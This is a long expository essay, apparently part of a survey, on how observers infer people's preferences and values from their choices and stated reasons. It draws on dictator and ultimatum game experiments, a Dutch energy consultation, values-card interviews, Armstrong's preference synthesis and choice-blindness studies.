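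The network makes some features matter more than others. The second dinner has the wrong wine for its soup, while the third has the right wine but the wrong soup for its main course. The second still ranks higher, because the two dinners differ only in the soup and the second has the right one. Violating the soup preference is therefore worse than violating the wine preference, although the diner never said that soup mattered more. An observer who draws an arrow between two features is also claiming that one matters more than the other, perhaps without noticing.

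The observer also has to know which features depend on which. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) uses causal knowledge to find such constraints. Its graphs show what causes what, and its condition specifies which independencies an agent's preferences should have to be compatible with them. For instance, if legroom matters to Ana only because it lets her arrive rested, it shouldn't matter once we know how rested she will be.

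### From values to a house

To compare options that differ in several ways, an observer needs some ranking of what matters. One approach, from *Arguing About Preferences And Decisions* by van der Weide, Dignum and colleagues, treats each value as a perspective, which orders outcomes from one point of view, such as cost or fun. Perspectives can influence one another. For example, if a central location makes a house more fun, a more central house is presumably more fun, though an exception could defeat that inference.

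In their example, someone who lives in a suburb considers a house downtown for $220,000. Three arguments apply:

- Staying put is better because it costs nothing.
- The house downtown is better because it is central and therefore more fun.
- Staying put is better because the suburb is quieter and therefore more comfortable.

The buyer ranks cost above fun and fun above comfort. The argument from fun defeats the one from comfort, but the argument from cost defeats the one from fun, so the observer concludes that the buyer prefers to stay.

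Another buyer may think that fun means living close to nature, and would disagree that a central location is fun. An observer who assumes that everyone enjoys city life is relying on a default about what "fun" means to that buyer.

Like the value ordering that could not explain Ana's taxi, this ranking ignores amounts. Van der Weide and colleagues admit that if cost matters most, a house that is one dollar cheaper ranks higher. The problem is more serious in their own example, where staying put costs nothing, so no house on the market could rank above it, even though the same buyer has a goal of spending up to $200,000. They suggest adding distances between attribute values, so that a large gain in fun could outweigh a small saving.

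### What justifies a default

The simplest justification for a default is that it is usually true. Mediterranean holidays are usually sunny, so someone observing the traveller will rarely be wrong to assume sunshine. This justification requires evidence about similar cases, and defaults supported by such evidence can still conflict. *Practical reasoning using values* (Teze, Perelló-Moragues et al., 2019) gives an example in which monthly inspections are a tentative reason to think that farms supervise their fertiliser use, while low spending on training is a tentative reason to think they don't. An observer who knows both facts needs a way to decide which default takes priority.

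Caution can justify a default assumption that is usually false. If a booking assistant doesn't know whether a passenger needs step-free access, it may be sensible to book an accessible seat even though most passengers don't need one. This justifies acting as if the passenger needs access, but not believing it. If the assistant records the booking as evidence of a preference, it will mistake its own caution for what the passenger wants.

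Simplicity is the weakest of these justifications. Neither of Kaci and van der Torre's completions uses more levels than the statements require, but the two differ on the lift. A simple ranking is a good starting point because it is easier to use and correct, but Ana's actual ranking need not be simple.

### Defaults and prior probabilities

An observer can also fill a gap with a prior probability. Suppose 80% of apartments like the one Paul is considering are near shops. An observer who uses a default concludes that this one is too, and that Paul prefers it to the villa. An observer who uses a prior instead concludes there is an 80% chance that Paul, knowing the facts, prefers the apartment.

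The difference grows when a conclusion depends on several uncertain steps. Visser and colleagues use the weakest-link principle, by which a conclusion is as certain as its least certain premise, so an argument with three equally certain premises is as certain as an argument with just one of them. But if each premise has an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only 51%. An observer who relies on several defaults at once can therefore become overconfident without making any unusual assumption.

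*Preference Construction* (2025) describes a way to estimate what share of the preference models compatible with someone's answers support a particular preference. Two complete rankings fit the dinner network, one for each order of the unranked pair, so each order has a share of one half. Treating that share as a probability assumes a prior in which both rankings are equally likely, which can't be inferred from the diner's statements.

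*GUIDE* (Tiwari, 2026) uses a language model's general knowledge and data about the available options to set the priors, then chooses questions that help revise them. In tests with simulated investors, it gave better early recommendations than previous methods or a language model alone. Good priors are most useful early on, when the user has answered few questions. But these tests cannot show how well the priors would suit real people with unusual preferences.

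### When to leave a pair unranked

An observer often needs no default. They can find the best dinner in the network by going through the features in order and choosing the preferred option for each. If the kitchen has run out of fish soup, this gives meat, vegetable soup and red wine. The unranked pair matters only if those two dinners are the best ones left. A seller who wants to list products from most to least preferred can use any order consistent with the network, as Boutilier and colleagues note, and a customer who dislikes the order can scroll down.

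Buying something on the customer's behalf is riskier. Suppose a wrong booking would cause Ana ten times as much trouble as answering a question. If the assistant is 80% sure that she prefers the train, booking it without asking carries twice as much expected trouble as asking. The assistant should leave the pair unranked and ask her unless it is more than 90% sure. A default such as "travellers like her normally prefer trains" is not enough to make this decision, because it does not give a probability.

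Asking may also reveal that Ana has never ranked the two journeys and cannot do so now. A prior of 80% would then not apply, because it divides the probability between two rankings and she has neither. The assistant can still help by telling her the fares, times and emissions, but it should leave the pair unranked until she decides.

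## The two methods applied to experiments on dividing money

Ana is an invented traveller, so her trips can't show which method better explains what real people do. Experiments on dividing money can help, because economists have analysed them with utility functions, while Atkinson and Bench-Capon have used arguments about values.

The simplest of these experiments is the dictator game. One person, the dictator, divides a sum of money with an anonymous stranger, who has to accept the result. The dictator knows every option and its outcome, so an observer has little reason to worry about false beliefs. A dictator who cared only about her own money would keep the whole sum.

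Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, ran the dictator game with $5 and with $10. Bolton, Katok and Zwick (1998), in *Dictator game giving*, report that 79% of the dictators with $10 gave something, 20% gave half, and the most common gift was $3. On average, dictators gave 22% of the $5 and 23% of the $10. The results were much the same in April and September, but people divided real money differently from imaginary money.

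Forsythe and colleagues also ran the ultimatum game, in which the stranger can reject the offer and leave both players with nothing. When they paid the players, the outcomes of the two games differed significantly, so they concluded that fairness alone could not explain the offers. Someone may make a generous offer in the ultimatum game because she fears the stranger would reject a smaller one, a motive that the dictator game removes.

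### Varying the price of giving

A $3 gift shows only which point a dictator likes best on a single budget line. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, varied the price of giving to learn more. They gave 176 economics students tokens to divide. Each token was worth some number of points to the dictator if she kept it, and often a different number to the stranger if she passed it on. A point was worth 10 cents. Most students made eight such decisions, and the 34 in the last session made eleven. The experimenters then carried out one decision, chosen at random.

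Here are two of the budgets, with the points that three kinds of dictator would end up with:

| Dictator's aim | 40 tokens, worth 3 points kept or 1 passed | 40 tokens, worth 1 point kept or 3 passed |
|---|---|---|
| Most for herself | 120 for her, 0 for the stranger | 40 for her, 0 for the stranger |
| Equal payoffs | 30 each | 30 each |
| Largest total | 120 for her, 0 for the stranger | 0 for her, 120 for the stranger |

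All three dictators satisfy the generalized axiom, which forbids cycles of revealed preference that contain a strict step. A dictator who passed 35 tokens on the first budget and only 5 on the second would violate it. She would get 15 points and the stranger 35 on the first budget, and the reverse on the second. On each budget, she could have produced the other result with about 27 of her 40 tokens.

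Of the 176 students, 18 violated at least one of the revealed-preference axioms, but for 14 of them a tiny change in their choices would have removed the violation. Only three scored below 0.95 on Afriat's measure of consistency, so Andreoni and Miller count more than 98% of the students as consistent with utility maximization. The test was reasonably demanding, since simulated dictators who chose at random violated the axioms 78% of the time on eight budgets and 95% of the time on eleven, far more often than a random shopper would have on Ana's two fruit budgets.

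The choices of 43% of the students fitted one of three simple utility functions exactly. If $s$ is the dictator's payoff and $o$ the stranger's, 40 students maximized $s$, 25 maximized the smaller of $s$ and $o$ (which makes the payoffs equal), and 11 maximized $s + o$. Andreoni and Miller sorted everyone else by the nearest of these types and estimated a more flexible function for each group:

$$U(s,o) = \bigl(a\,s^{\rho} + (1-a)\,o^{\rho}\bigr)^{1/\rho}.$$

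The number $a$ is the weight on the dictator's own payoff, and $\rho$ describes how readily she lets one payoff fall so that the other can rise. The estimates imply that the three groups keep these shares of their tokens:

| Nearest type | Giving a point costs 2 points | Giving a point costs 1 point | Giving a point costs half a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most for herself | 98% | 95% | 87% |
| Equal payoffs | 57% | 62% | 66% |
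| Largest total | 91% | 72% | 38% |

In an ordinary dictator game, where the recipient gains one point for each point the dictator gives up, the last two groups behave fairly similarly. But when the recipient gains more than one point for each point given up, the group closest to equal payoffs keeps more tokens and the group closest to the largest total keeps far fewer. An observer who had seen only the ordinary game could hardly have told which of the two groups a dictator belonged to.

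These functions assume that more money for either person is never worse. In the last session, Andreoni and Miller tested this by fixing the division of tokens and letting students choose what every token was worth, from 0 to 10 cents. With 10 tokens for herself and 130 for the stranger, a student could set the payoffs at $1 and $13 or reduce both. Eight of the 34 students reduced both payoffs at least once, mostly when the stranger stood to get more. The finding that 98% were consistent comes from budgets that gave nobody a way to destroy money. Even when the analysis allowed for jealousy, only four of the eight made choices that fitted convex preferences, the usual shape in economics.

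### What each division implies about values

Atkinson and Bench-Capon consider five ways to divide 100 units of money and five values: the dictator's own money, the other person's money, giving, image and equality. Giving stands for the pleasure of making a gift, and image for not appearing mean. Using their argument scheme, they label each division with the values it promotes or demotes when both people start with nothing:

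| Dictator / other person | Promotes | Demotes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | Own money | Image, equality |
| 70 / 30 | Own money, other's money, giving | Equality |
| 50 / 50 | Own money, other's money, giving, equality | None |
| 30 / 70 | Own money, other's money, giving | Equality |
| 0 / 100 | Other's money, giving | Equality |

In this model, more money for the agent is always better, but any gift satisfies the value of giving as well as any other. One can therefore object to a division because another would leave the agent more money, but not because another would be a bigger gift.

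Suppose Ana is the dictator and keeps everything. Her only argument is that this promotes her own money. The four objections are that keeping everything demotes equality, demotes image, rules out promoting the other person's money and rules out giving. No argument attacks these objections, so Ana can resist them only by ranking her own money above each of the other four values.

If she splits the money equally, she could have done better for herself by keeping 70 or 100, and better for the other person by giving 70 or 100. Any other gift would have satisfied the value of giving just as well. The even split is better than every alternative only in terms of equality, so she must rank equality above own money, other's money and giving. Her choice doesn't show where she ranks image, because an even split doesn't look mean. If she gives everything away, she must rank the other person's money above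 both her own money and equality.

A split in which Ana keeps 70 and gives 30 is harder to interpret. She must rank her own money above the other person's, or she would have kept 30 and given 70. She must rank either giving or image above her own money, or she would have kept everything. She must also rank something above equality, or she would have split the money evenly.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon assume that people usually put their own money above the other person's, and derive a rule from this. A dictator who ranks their own money first keeps everything. One who ranks giving or image above their own money, and their own money above equality, keeps 70. Everyone else splits evenly. The five values can be ordered in 120 ways, and 60 of these put the dictator's own money above the other person's. Under the rule, 24 of the 60 lead to keeping everything, 16 to a 70/30 split and 20 to an even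 split.

In the 16 orders that lead to a 70/30 split, own money comes second or third. An observer who sees Ana give 30 therefore can't tell whether she enjoys giving or wants to avoid looking mean, or how she ranks equality against the other person's money.

The rule also disagrees with the earlier derivation on five of the 20 orders that lead to an even split. These five place giving above equality. The rule looks right here, because someone who cares most about giving and next about equality can satisfy both by giving half. An even split is therefore weaker evidence than the derivation suggests, since it doesn't show that equality ranks above giving.

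### When dictators may also take

Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving*, found that letting subjects take the other person's money as well as give can reverse their generosity. Abraham and Krčál (2026), in *Dictator giving when recipients can opt out*, likewise describe people's willingness to give as very sensitive to this change.

That is hard to explain with a utility function defined only over the two payoffs. Suppose Ana gives €2 when she can give anything from nothing to €5, and the experimenter then also lets her take up to €5. If €2 was her favourite gift, it should still be her favourite. If she now gives nothing, she violates the weak axiom, because both options were available both times. Taking €1 would not violate it, because she could not take money before, but no utility function with the usual convex shape would fit her choices. She preferred giving €2 to giving nothing,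 so going further and taking €1 should not make her better off than giving €2.

A utility theorist can include more factors in the utility function. Andreoni and Miller allow preferences to depend on features of the game, such as anonymity and wording, but leave the details to later research. Korenok, Millner and Razzolini (2011) varied how much money recipients already had. Concern for the two payoffs alone could explain the choices of 40% of their dictators, and a function that also included the act of giving could explain 66%. *A Kuhn–Tucker model for behaviour in dictator games* (Moffatt and Zevallos, 2021) estimates one utility function over the two payoffs from a series of giving and taking tasks. Fitting such a function to both kinds of task does not by itself explain why a new option to take would stop someone from giving.

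Atkinson and Bench-Capon attribute the reversal to the starting division. In their taking game, the other person begins with all 100 and the dictator decides how much to take. The possible final divisions are the same as before, so a utility function over payoffs predicts the same choice. But the dictator can't make a gift in this game, so the value of giving no longer applies. Taking 30, 50 or 70 now promotes equality because the starting division was so unequal.

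This game could narrow down the 16 orders that fit the 70/30 split. In six of them, only giving ranks above own money, so dictators with those orders should take everything when they have no chance to give. In the other ten, image ranks above own money, so the dictators should still stop at 70 to avoid looking mean.

However, the taking game simplifies Bardsley's experiment. If an experimenter adds taking to the existing options, Ana can still make a gift, so losing the chance to give can't explain why she stops. Concern for her image is a better candidate, because keeping what she has may no longer look mean when she could have taken more. The model's labels currently depend on the starting and final amounts. To represent image, it would need labels that depend on the other options, like politeness in Dietrich and List's fruit baskets.

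Atkinson and Bench-Capon add that the presentation may change how people rank their values. A dictator who sees an unfair starting position may care more about equality, and one who starts with all the money may care more about giving. This is plausible, but it makes the model harder to test, because an observer could explain any change in behaviour as a change in the ranking.

It can also be unclear what starting position a dictator has in mind. Forsythe and colleagues told each pair that the money had been "provisionally allocated" to them. According to Bolton and colleagues, Elizabeth Hoffman and others replied that this wording suggested the money belonged to both players. In two of their experiments, Hoffman's team kept even the experimenter from knowing how much each dictator gave. In the first of these, about two thirds of dictators gave nothing and fewer than 6% gave half. Bolton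 and colleagues tested anonymity separately and found no effect, which casts doubt on this result as evidence that image matters. They attribute the differences between studies to the written instructions.

The model is too flexible about image as a motive. Atkinson and Bench-Capon allow that a dictator may not want to appear mean even to herself, in which case concern for image is compatible with either result. To test this motive, an observer would have to specify whose opinion matters.

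Bardsley thinks the evidence favours another explanation, that giving is partly an artefact of the experiment. If someone hands you money and asks how much you want to give away, you may feel that you are supposed to give some. An observer who ignored this would mistake compliance for generosity, whether they were fitting a utility function or a value ordering.

### Offers that the other person can reject

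In the ultimatum game, the proposer also has to consider how the other person will respond. According to a review of 37 papers, proposers offer 40% on average, and responders reject 16% of offers. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2017), in *Taking Account of the Actions of Others in Value-based Reasoning*, model the proposer's decision with four kinds of offer: low (below 35%), fair (35 to 50%), equal and very high. There are six values: each player's money, each player's contentment, generosity and equality. The proposer gives each value a weight and calculates

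$$EU(\text{offer}) = p\,u(\text{accepted}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{rejected}),$$

where $p$ is the probability of acceptance and $u$ adds up the weighted gains and losses in the six values.

This is very close to multi-attribute utility theory. In their earlier article on the dictator game, Atkinson and Bench-Capon objected that people are bad at attaching numbers to their interests and that some benefits can't be traded off. The later model gives up the advantages of avoiding such numbers and trade-offs in order to handle risk, but it still presents the results as arguments that an adviser and a proposer could discuss.

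To evaluate the model, they chose weights for seven of the fifteen small-scale societies in which Joseph Henrich and colleagues had studied the ultimatum game:

| Society | Main assumption about values | Predicted offer | Most common offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamelara, who hunt whales in large crews | Generosity matters most | Equal | 50% |
| Orma, who trade a lot | The responder's contentment matters most | Equal | 50% |
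| Machiguenga, who cooperate little outside the family | Only own money matters | Low | Under 25% |
| Ache, who share meat willingly | Generosity matters as much as own money | Equal | 50% |
| Hadza, who share meat reluctantly | As for the Ache, but without generosity | Equal if $p$ is below 0.4, otherwise low | 50% in a large camp, 20% in a small one |
| Gnau and Au, who are wary of obligations from gifts | The proposer's contentment matters most | Fair if $p$ is below 0.4, otherwise low | Gnau 40%, Au 30% |

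The model's most impressive predictions are for the Hadza. Responders in the large camp rejected 80% of low offers, and the model correctly predicts that proposers there made equal offers. In the small camp, responders rejected 31% of low offers, and the model correctly predicts low offers. The same weights explain both results because proposers in the two camps faced different risks of rejection.

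The model fits the Gnau less well than Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest. They count the common 40% offer as a success for the model because the Gnau rejected many offers. But the rejection rate was 40%, so the chance of acceptance was 60%, and at that level the model predicts a low offer. The model would predict the 40% offer only if the Gnau accepted low offers much less often than offers in general.

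Whether an offer counts as low also depends on the cutoff. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Value Based Reasoning and the Actions of Others* uses an earlier version of the model, with the cutoff between low and fair offers at 40% instead of 35%. The average Gnau offer was 38%, which is low in the earlier version and fair in the later one.

A more serious limitation is that the weights come from Atkinson and Bench-Capon's own opinions about each society. They chose up to six numbers per society and compared the result with broad categories of offer that they already knew. This shows that differences in values could produce the observed pattern, but it does not test whether they did. Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest measuring people's values with a questionnaire first and then predicting how they will play.

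### How the two analyses compare

Applying the five-value model to Andreoni and Miller's budgets gives a more direct comparison. Ranking own money first explains the 40 students who always kept everything, and ranking equality first explains the 25 who equalized the payoffs. But the model can't explain the 11 who maximized the total, because they gave everything away when giving was cheap and kept everything when it was expensive. The first choice requires ranking the other person's money above their own, and the second requires the reverse.

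Adding a sixth value, the size of the total, would solve the problem. The ordinary dictator game could not have shown that this value was missing, because every division of 100 adds up to 100. The two-payoff utility function has a similar limitation, because the price experiment could not show whether dictators would stop giving once they were allowed to take. In both cases, the analyst's list of motives looked complete until an experimenter offered a different kind of choice.

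The analyses also differ in how easily the observed choices could have contradicted them. Each of the five divisions has some value ordering that justifies it, so no single choice can refute the value model. No single choice can violate the generalized axiom either, but Andreoni and Miller observed each student make at least eight choices, on budgets where most sets of random choices would have violated it.

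An experimenter could test the value model in a similar way by asking the same person to play from different starting positions. For example, someone who keeps everything when both players start with nothing must rank her own money first. If she then takes only half when the other person starts with 100, no fixed ordering of the five values explains both choices. The cross-cultural evaluation does not include such a test.

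Andreoni and Miller also used their estimates to predict other people's behaviour. The predictions were close to average giving in several earlier dictator games, but the comparison left out two prominent studies with strict anonymity, in which people gave only 9% and 15% on average. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by not cooperating but both do better if both cooperate, they predicted a cooperation rate between 6% and 22%, and the actual rate was 20%. In games where people contribute to a shared fund, the predictions were roughly right for the first round but too high for the last. So the fitted functions are useful for predicting how people respond to a new price, but less reliable when the social setting changes.

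The value model is more helpful for thinking about a new setting, because an observer can ask which motives the change would affect. Removing the chance to give should affect people who enjoy giving, and anonymity should affect people who worry about what others think. But the model covers only a few divisions and does not include estimates of how many people hold each ordering, so it can suggest the direction of a change in behavior but not its size.

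Asking people about their choices could make the list of values less dependent on the analyst. *Modeling Human Decision Making with Defeasible Logic Programming* (2020) presents defeasible rules for the dictator game that reproduce people's answers to a survey. Such answers can suggest motives that an analyst would have missed, but people may not divide real money the way they say they would divide imaginary money.

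## Learning values from choices together with stated reasons

If Ana said she took the train because it is cleaner, the observer would have evidence about her reasons that ten more train trips could not provide. Several researchers have therefore tried to learn people's values from their explanations as well as their choices. They have to decide what to do when the two conflict, and whether people can explain their own behaviour at all.

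### Points and written reasons in a Dutch consultation

In spring 2020 the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân in the Netherlands asked citizens what mattered to them in its future energy policy. Each of the 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six policies, such as letting the municipality take the lead, leaving residents to do it themselves, or generating energy on a large scale in a few places. They could also write a reason for each policy they gave points to, and 876 wrote at least one. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) uses these answers to estimate how each participant ranked five values: cost-effectiveness, nature, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

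Annotators had marked the values expressed in each of the 3,229 written reasons. Liscio and colleagues counted a value as relevant to a policy if at least 20 of the reasons for that policy expressed it. A participant's score for a value is the total number of points she gave to the policies it is relevant to.

Suppose Ana gives 70 points to leaving residents to do it themselves and 30 to large-scale generation. All five values are relevant to the first policy, but only cost-effectiveness and nature are relevant to the second. Those two values therefore score 100 and the other three score 70. She explains only her first choice, and writes that people should decide for themselves. Her estimated ranking depends on how the observer uses that reason:

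| Rule | Ana's estimated ranking |
|---|---|
| Use only her points | Cost-effectiveness and nature, then the other three |
| Use only her reasons | Self-determination, then the other four |
| Use her reasons to break ties | Cost-effectiveness and nature, then self-determination, then leadership and cooperation |
| Let her reasons override her points | Self-determination, leadership and cooperation, then cost-effectiveness and nature |

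The overriding rule assumes that the list of relevant values was wrong for Ana. Cost-effectiveness and nature outscored self-determination, but she didn't mention them when she explained her first choice, so the rule stops counting them as relevant to that choice. Their scores fall from 100 to 30, with the odd side effect that leadership and cooperation now rank above them, although she mentioned none of the four.

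Another rule handles conflicting reasons. Suppose someone cites leadership to defend municipal control and self-determination to defend residents' control, and both values are relevant to both policies. For that person, the rule then stops counting leadership as relevant to residents' control and self-determination as relevant to municipal control. Liscio and colleagues' full method applies this rule first, then the overriding rule, then the tie-breaker, and would put self-determination alone at the top of Ana's ranking.

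They give reasons priority because they follow the philosopher Samuel Scheffler in holding that to value something is partly to treat it as a reason when deliberating. On this view, if a value shaped Ana's choice, it should appear in her explanation. That is plausible for the values people mention, but less so for those they leave out. Ana may have left out cost because she thought it was obvious.

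To test the method, two evaluators read participants' points and reasons and judged which of two values each participant ranked higher. Where the evaluators agreed, the full method matched their answers 2.64 times as well as the points alone. This is less impressive than it sounds, partly because cost-effectiveness was relevant to every policy, so the points alone put it first or joint first for everyone, whatever they chose. The evaluators had also read the reasons, which favours any method that uses them, and using reasons alone worked almost as well as the full method. The evaluators agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons they both made, and nobody asked the participants which value they ranked higher.

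Liscio and colleagues also designed software to ask follow-up questions. It would pick the participants whose points and reasons implied the most different rankings of values, and ask them whether it had labeled their reasons correctly. Their answers would train the language model that labels everyone else's reasons. In a simulation that used the annotators' labels as the answers, this method worked no better than picking participants at random. The software tended to pick people who had written very little. Their reasons left most values tied, so their two rankings differed mostly because information was missing. Real conversations might work better, because participants could add reasons or change their points.

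### Interviews about what people look for

Liscio and colleagues accept people's written reasons as given. Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, proposes an interview to find out whether a reason expresses a value. He starts from attentional policies, the things a person habitually looks for when choosing. One shopper looks for low prices and another for durability, so they consider different options before choosing.

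Some of these policies are only a means to an end, as when a driver watches the road to avoid crashing. Others seem to the person to be part of living well. Someone may be open with her friends because she thinks openness is part of a good friendship, whatever else it brings her. Edelman counts only policies of this kind as values. If Ana says that she looks for clean ways to travel, his questions for her would be roughly these:

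- Which clean options has she considered recently, and when does she not bother to look? Someone who really has the policy can give details.
- Why is it a good policy? A single goal suggests a means to an end, while many loosely connected reasons suggest a value.
- If looking for clean options made no difference to that goal, would she be glad to stop?
- Would she let a clone do it for her?

The interviewer must also find out whether the value guided the choice. In Edelman's example, Janet takes a soul-crushing job so her children can eat, and says she believes in taking responsibility for her family. If that value guided her search, she would have considered many ways of taking responsibility, but if she was desperate for money, she would have looked only at jobs that paid enough. In the second case, Edelman would not count the job as a meaningful choice, and he would want recommender systems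 and welfare economists to leave it out of their calculations. They could instead ask Janet whether she wished she'd had better options.

The interview would stop an observer from concluding that Janet likes the job. But leaving out her choice seems wrong, because feeding her children obviously matters to her, and a job centre that ignored her choice would serve her badly. It would be better to keep the choice and record how few options she had. Edelman writes that the signs of a value almost always occur together, but he gives no data and does not claim that anyone could run such interviews on a large scale.

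In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) used a chatbot to interview 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, about what ChatGPT should consider when answering a difficult question. One question came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another from a parent whose son refused to do his homework. If a participant replied with a slogan, the chatbot asked what they had paid attention to in similar choices of their own, or what someone they admired would pay attention to. It then wrote a "values card", a titled list of these things that the participant could edit. The process produced a card for 97% of participants.

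The cards are much more specific than single words. "Honesty" can have one card about matching claims to the strength of the evidence and another about noticing whether one's words feel true. Two people who both say they value honesty might disagree about which card describes them.

Next, GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether each character had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues drew an arrow between two cards when most participants agreed that one was wiser in a given context. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. They used PageRank to find the wisest values, which gives a card more credit for beating cards that have themselves beaten others. "Informed Autonomy", the most common card among women who had considered an abortion, rose to the top of this ranking as more people took part, although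 it slipped slightly in a simple count of votes.

This gives a collective ranking for a particular context, not an estimate of what any one participant would choose. Among participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their own card had ended up in a fair position. These figures measure satisfaction, not whether the cards predict anyone's choices or whether a model trained on the graph would behave well. Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet trained such a model. They admit that GPT-4's biases may have influenced the graph, because it was instructed to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They could check this by showing other participants stories with the same change reversed.

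### Thick models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI developers and institutions should generally represent values with structured models, which it calls "thick models of value". These models restrict what can count as a value and record how values support or correct one another.

Part of their case builds on Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' objection that preferences leave out much of what values mean to people. Someone who puts her career before her relationships may be ambitious or may be giving in to social pressure, and her preference ordering is the same either way. The problem with written principles is that they can be ambiguous. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to be helpful doesn't settle whether an AI system should supply them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts without giving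 the answers.

Edelman and colleagues describe four ways to add structure. A modeller can limit what values may be about, as Klingefjord and colleagues do when they exclude mere means to an end. She can require a link to real practices, so that a rule counts as a norm only if a community accepts it. She can ask whether a value remains useful across people and situations. Or she can accept a new value only if it improves on an old one, for instance by explaining when to put honesty before tact.

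They also argue that nobody can learn values without some theory of what values are. An observer could ask about infinitely many comparisons, and to find out whether Ana values integrity, the observer must already understand that keeping promises under pressure is relevant. This is a good argument, and the experiments on dividing money support it, because the motives that appeared depended on which choices the experimenters offered. But it shows only that an observer needs a theory to choose questions, not that the observer needs one that rejects some of the answers.

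Edelman and colleagues compare their restrictions to a grammar, which limits how people can say things but not what they say. The comparison is not quite right, because a rule that excludes acquiring wealth on the grounds that it is only a means also excludes a value held by anyone who cares about wealth for its own sake. They describe their approach as "still mostly theoretical", and their main worked example is the moral graph, so they contribute a research programme but little new evidence.

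### A utility function from partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong, who with Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from mistakes, has proposed looking for preferences in people's thoughts. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes the proposal as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning. The AI system does most of the inferring, but people have to build in the right assumptions.

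Armstrong's method starts from partial preferences, which compare two situations that differ in one respect within a person's own mental model, as when someone wishes she were rich instead of poor. His earlier result does not rule out finding these, because it concerned only what people do. He accepts that treating them as a person's preferences is a normative assumption.

The procedure has four steps:

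1. Ask the person short hypothetical questions that lead her into as little new thinking as possible, and record how strongly she holds each partial preference.
2. Group similar partial preferences together and extend each group to situations the person has not considered.
3. Adjust their weights according to her meta-preferences, which are preferences about what preferences to have.
4. Add everything up into a single utility function.

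Suppose Ana's preference for speed has a weight of 3 and her preference for low emissions has a weight of 2, so she flies instead of taking the train. She also wishes she were less impatient, and in Armstrong's scheme this meta-preference, with a weight of 2, could lower the weight on speed to 1. The final utility function then ranks the train above the plane, although Ana keeps flying. Armstrong wants this because, as he explains in an earlier post, *Learning (meta-)preferences*, when people say one thing and do another, an AI system could reasonably treat either as their true preference.

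In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong imagines a robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes from a conveyor belt into bins. The robot dislikes letting eggs move along the belt but has no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg elsewhere. The method fills this gap by giving both situations the same average utility. As a result, an egg at one end of the belt gets a positive value, though intuitively there should only be penalties. The robot's meta-preference that only the bins should matter removes the problem. A person with a similar gap might lack such a meta-preference, and the arbitrary numbers would then stay in her utility function.

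The example illustrates the method but does not test it. Armstrong invented the robot's preferences and assumed that machine learning would ignore irrelevant differences in the questions' wording. With real people, a researcher would also have to work out which mental states stand for "rich" or "train". The same labeling problem arose in Alice's poker game.

### Reasons invented afterwards

All of these proposals except perhaps Armstrong's depend on people explaining themselves, and people are often bad at it. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, subjects compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned its position, and subjects described nonexistent differences between the stockings.

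In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues had subjects choose between two faces, secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one, and asked the subjects why they had chosen it. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that subjects noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had not made. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In later experiments on moral and political attitudes, subjects noticed between a third and a half of the swaps.

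Wu tried the same thing with 50 people comparing answers from an AI system. Four times each, the page that asked them to justify their choice presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected. They noticed 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant had chosen an answer that explained Lucifer's link with the planet Venus. The page then showed an answer that called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

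An observer who learned values from these justifications would sometimes learn the wrong ones. The experiment is weaker evidence that the original choices are unreliable. Wu suggests that the preference data used to train AI systems may be unstable in the same way, but people's answers aren't swapped in ordinary training, so the first click still records what they picked. Participants also saw only one answer on the justification page, and some may have forgotten the other. Some who reported no swap gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so their explanations still contained some information about it.

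The best reply to the objection is that reasons can show what a person would endorse even when they do not show what moved her. Ana may be wrong that she took the train because of emissions, and still want a booking assistant to keep her emissions down. The test is then whether she stands by that reason when acting on it has a drawback, such as two extra hours of travel. This reply helps Klingefjord and colleagues, who are looking for values that people endorse. It helps Liscio and colleagues much less, because they assume that a written reason reveals the values behind a choice.

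But people may endorse whatever an interviewer says they believe. Wu cites experiments in which researchers swapped people's choices and this changed what they chose later, and one in which reversing people's stated political attitudes shifted how they intended to vote. A chatbot that writes someone's values card could therefore give her a value she did not have before. The 89.1% who felt well represented would be better evidence if Klingefjord and colleagues had also shown some participants a card that did not match their interview.

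Relying on choices alone would not avoid the problem, because asking Ana to choose can change what she prefers, just as asking her to explain can. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. People also favour a medical treatment more when the doctor describes its results as survival rates instead of death rates.

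### Language models as interpreters

Using the reasons of thousands of people will probably require a language model to read them. Liscio and colleagues trained one on the Dutch consultation. It scored 0.64 on a measure that combines missed values and false alarms, where 1 is perfect.

The kinds of mistakes a model makes matter as much as how often it makes them. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) gives models short texts and asks them to choose, from the ten values in Schwartz's theory, the main value each text expresses and two alternatives. Across 20,000 model-text pairs, it studies which values models mistake for which others, and how much this distorts a person's overall profile. If a model often mistook concern for friends and family for concern for humanity, the error would distort everyone's ranking in the same direction, and giving the model more of their writing would not correct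 it.

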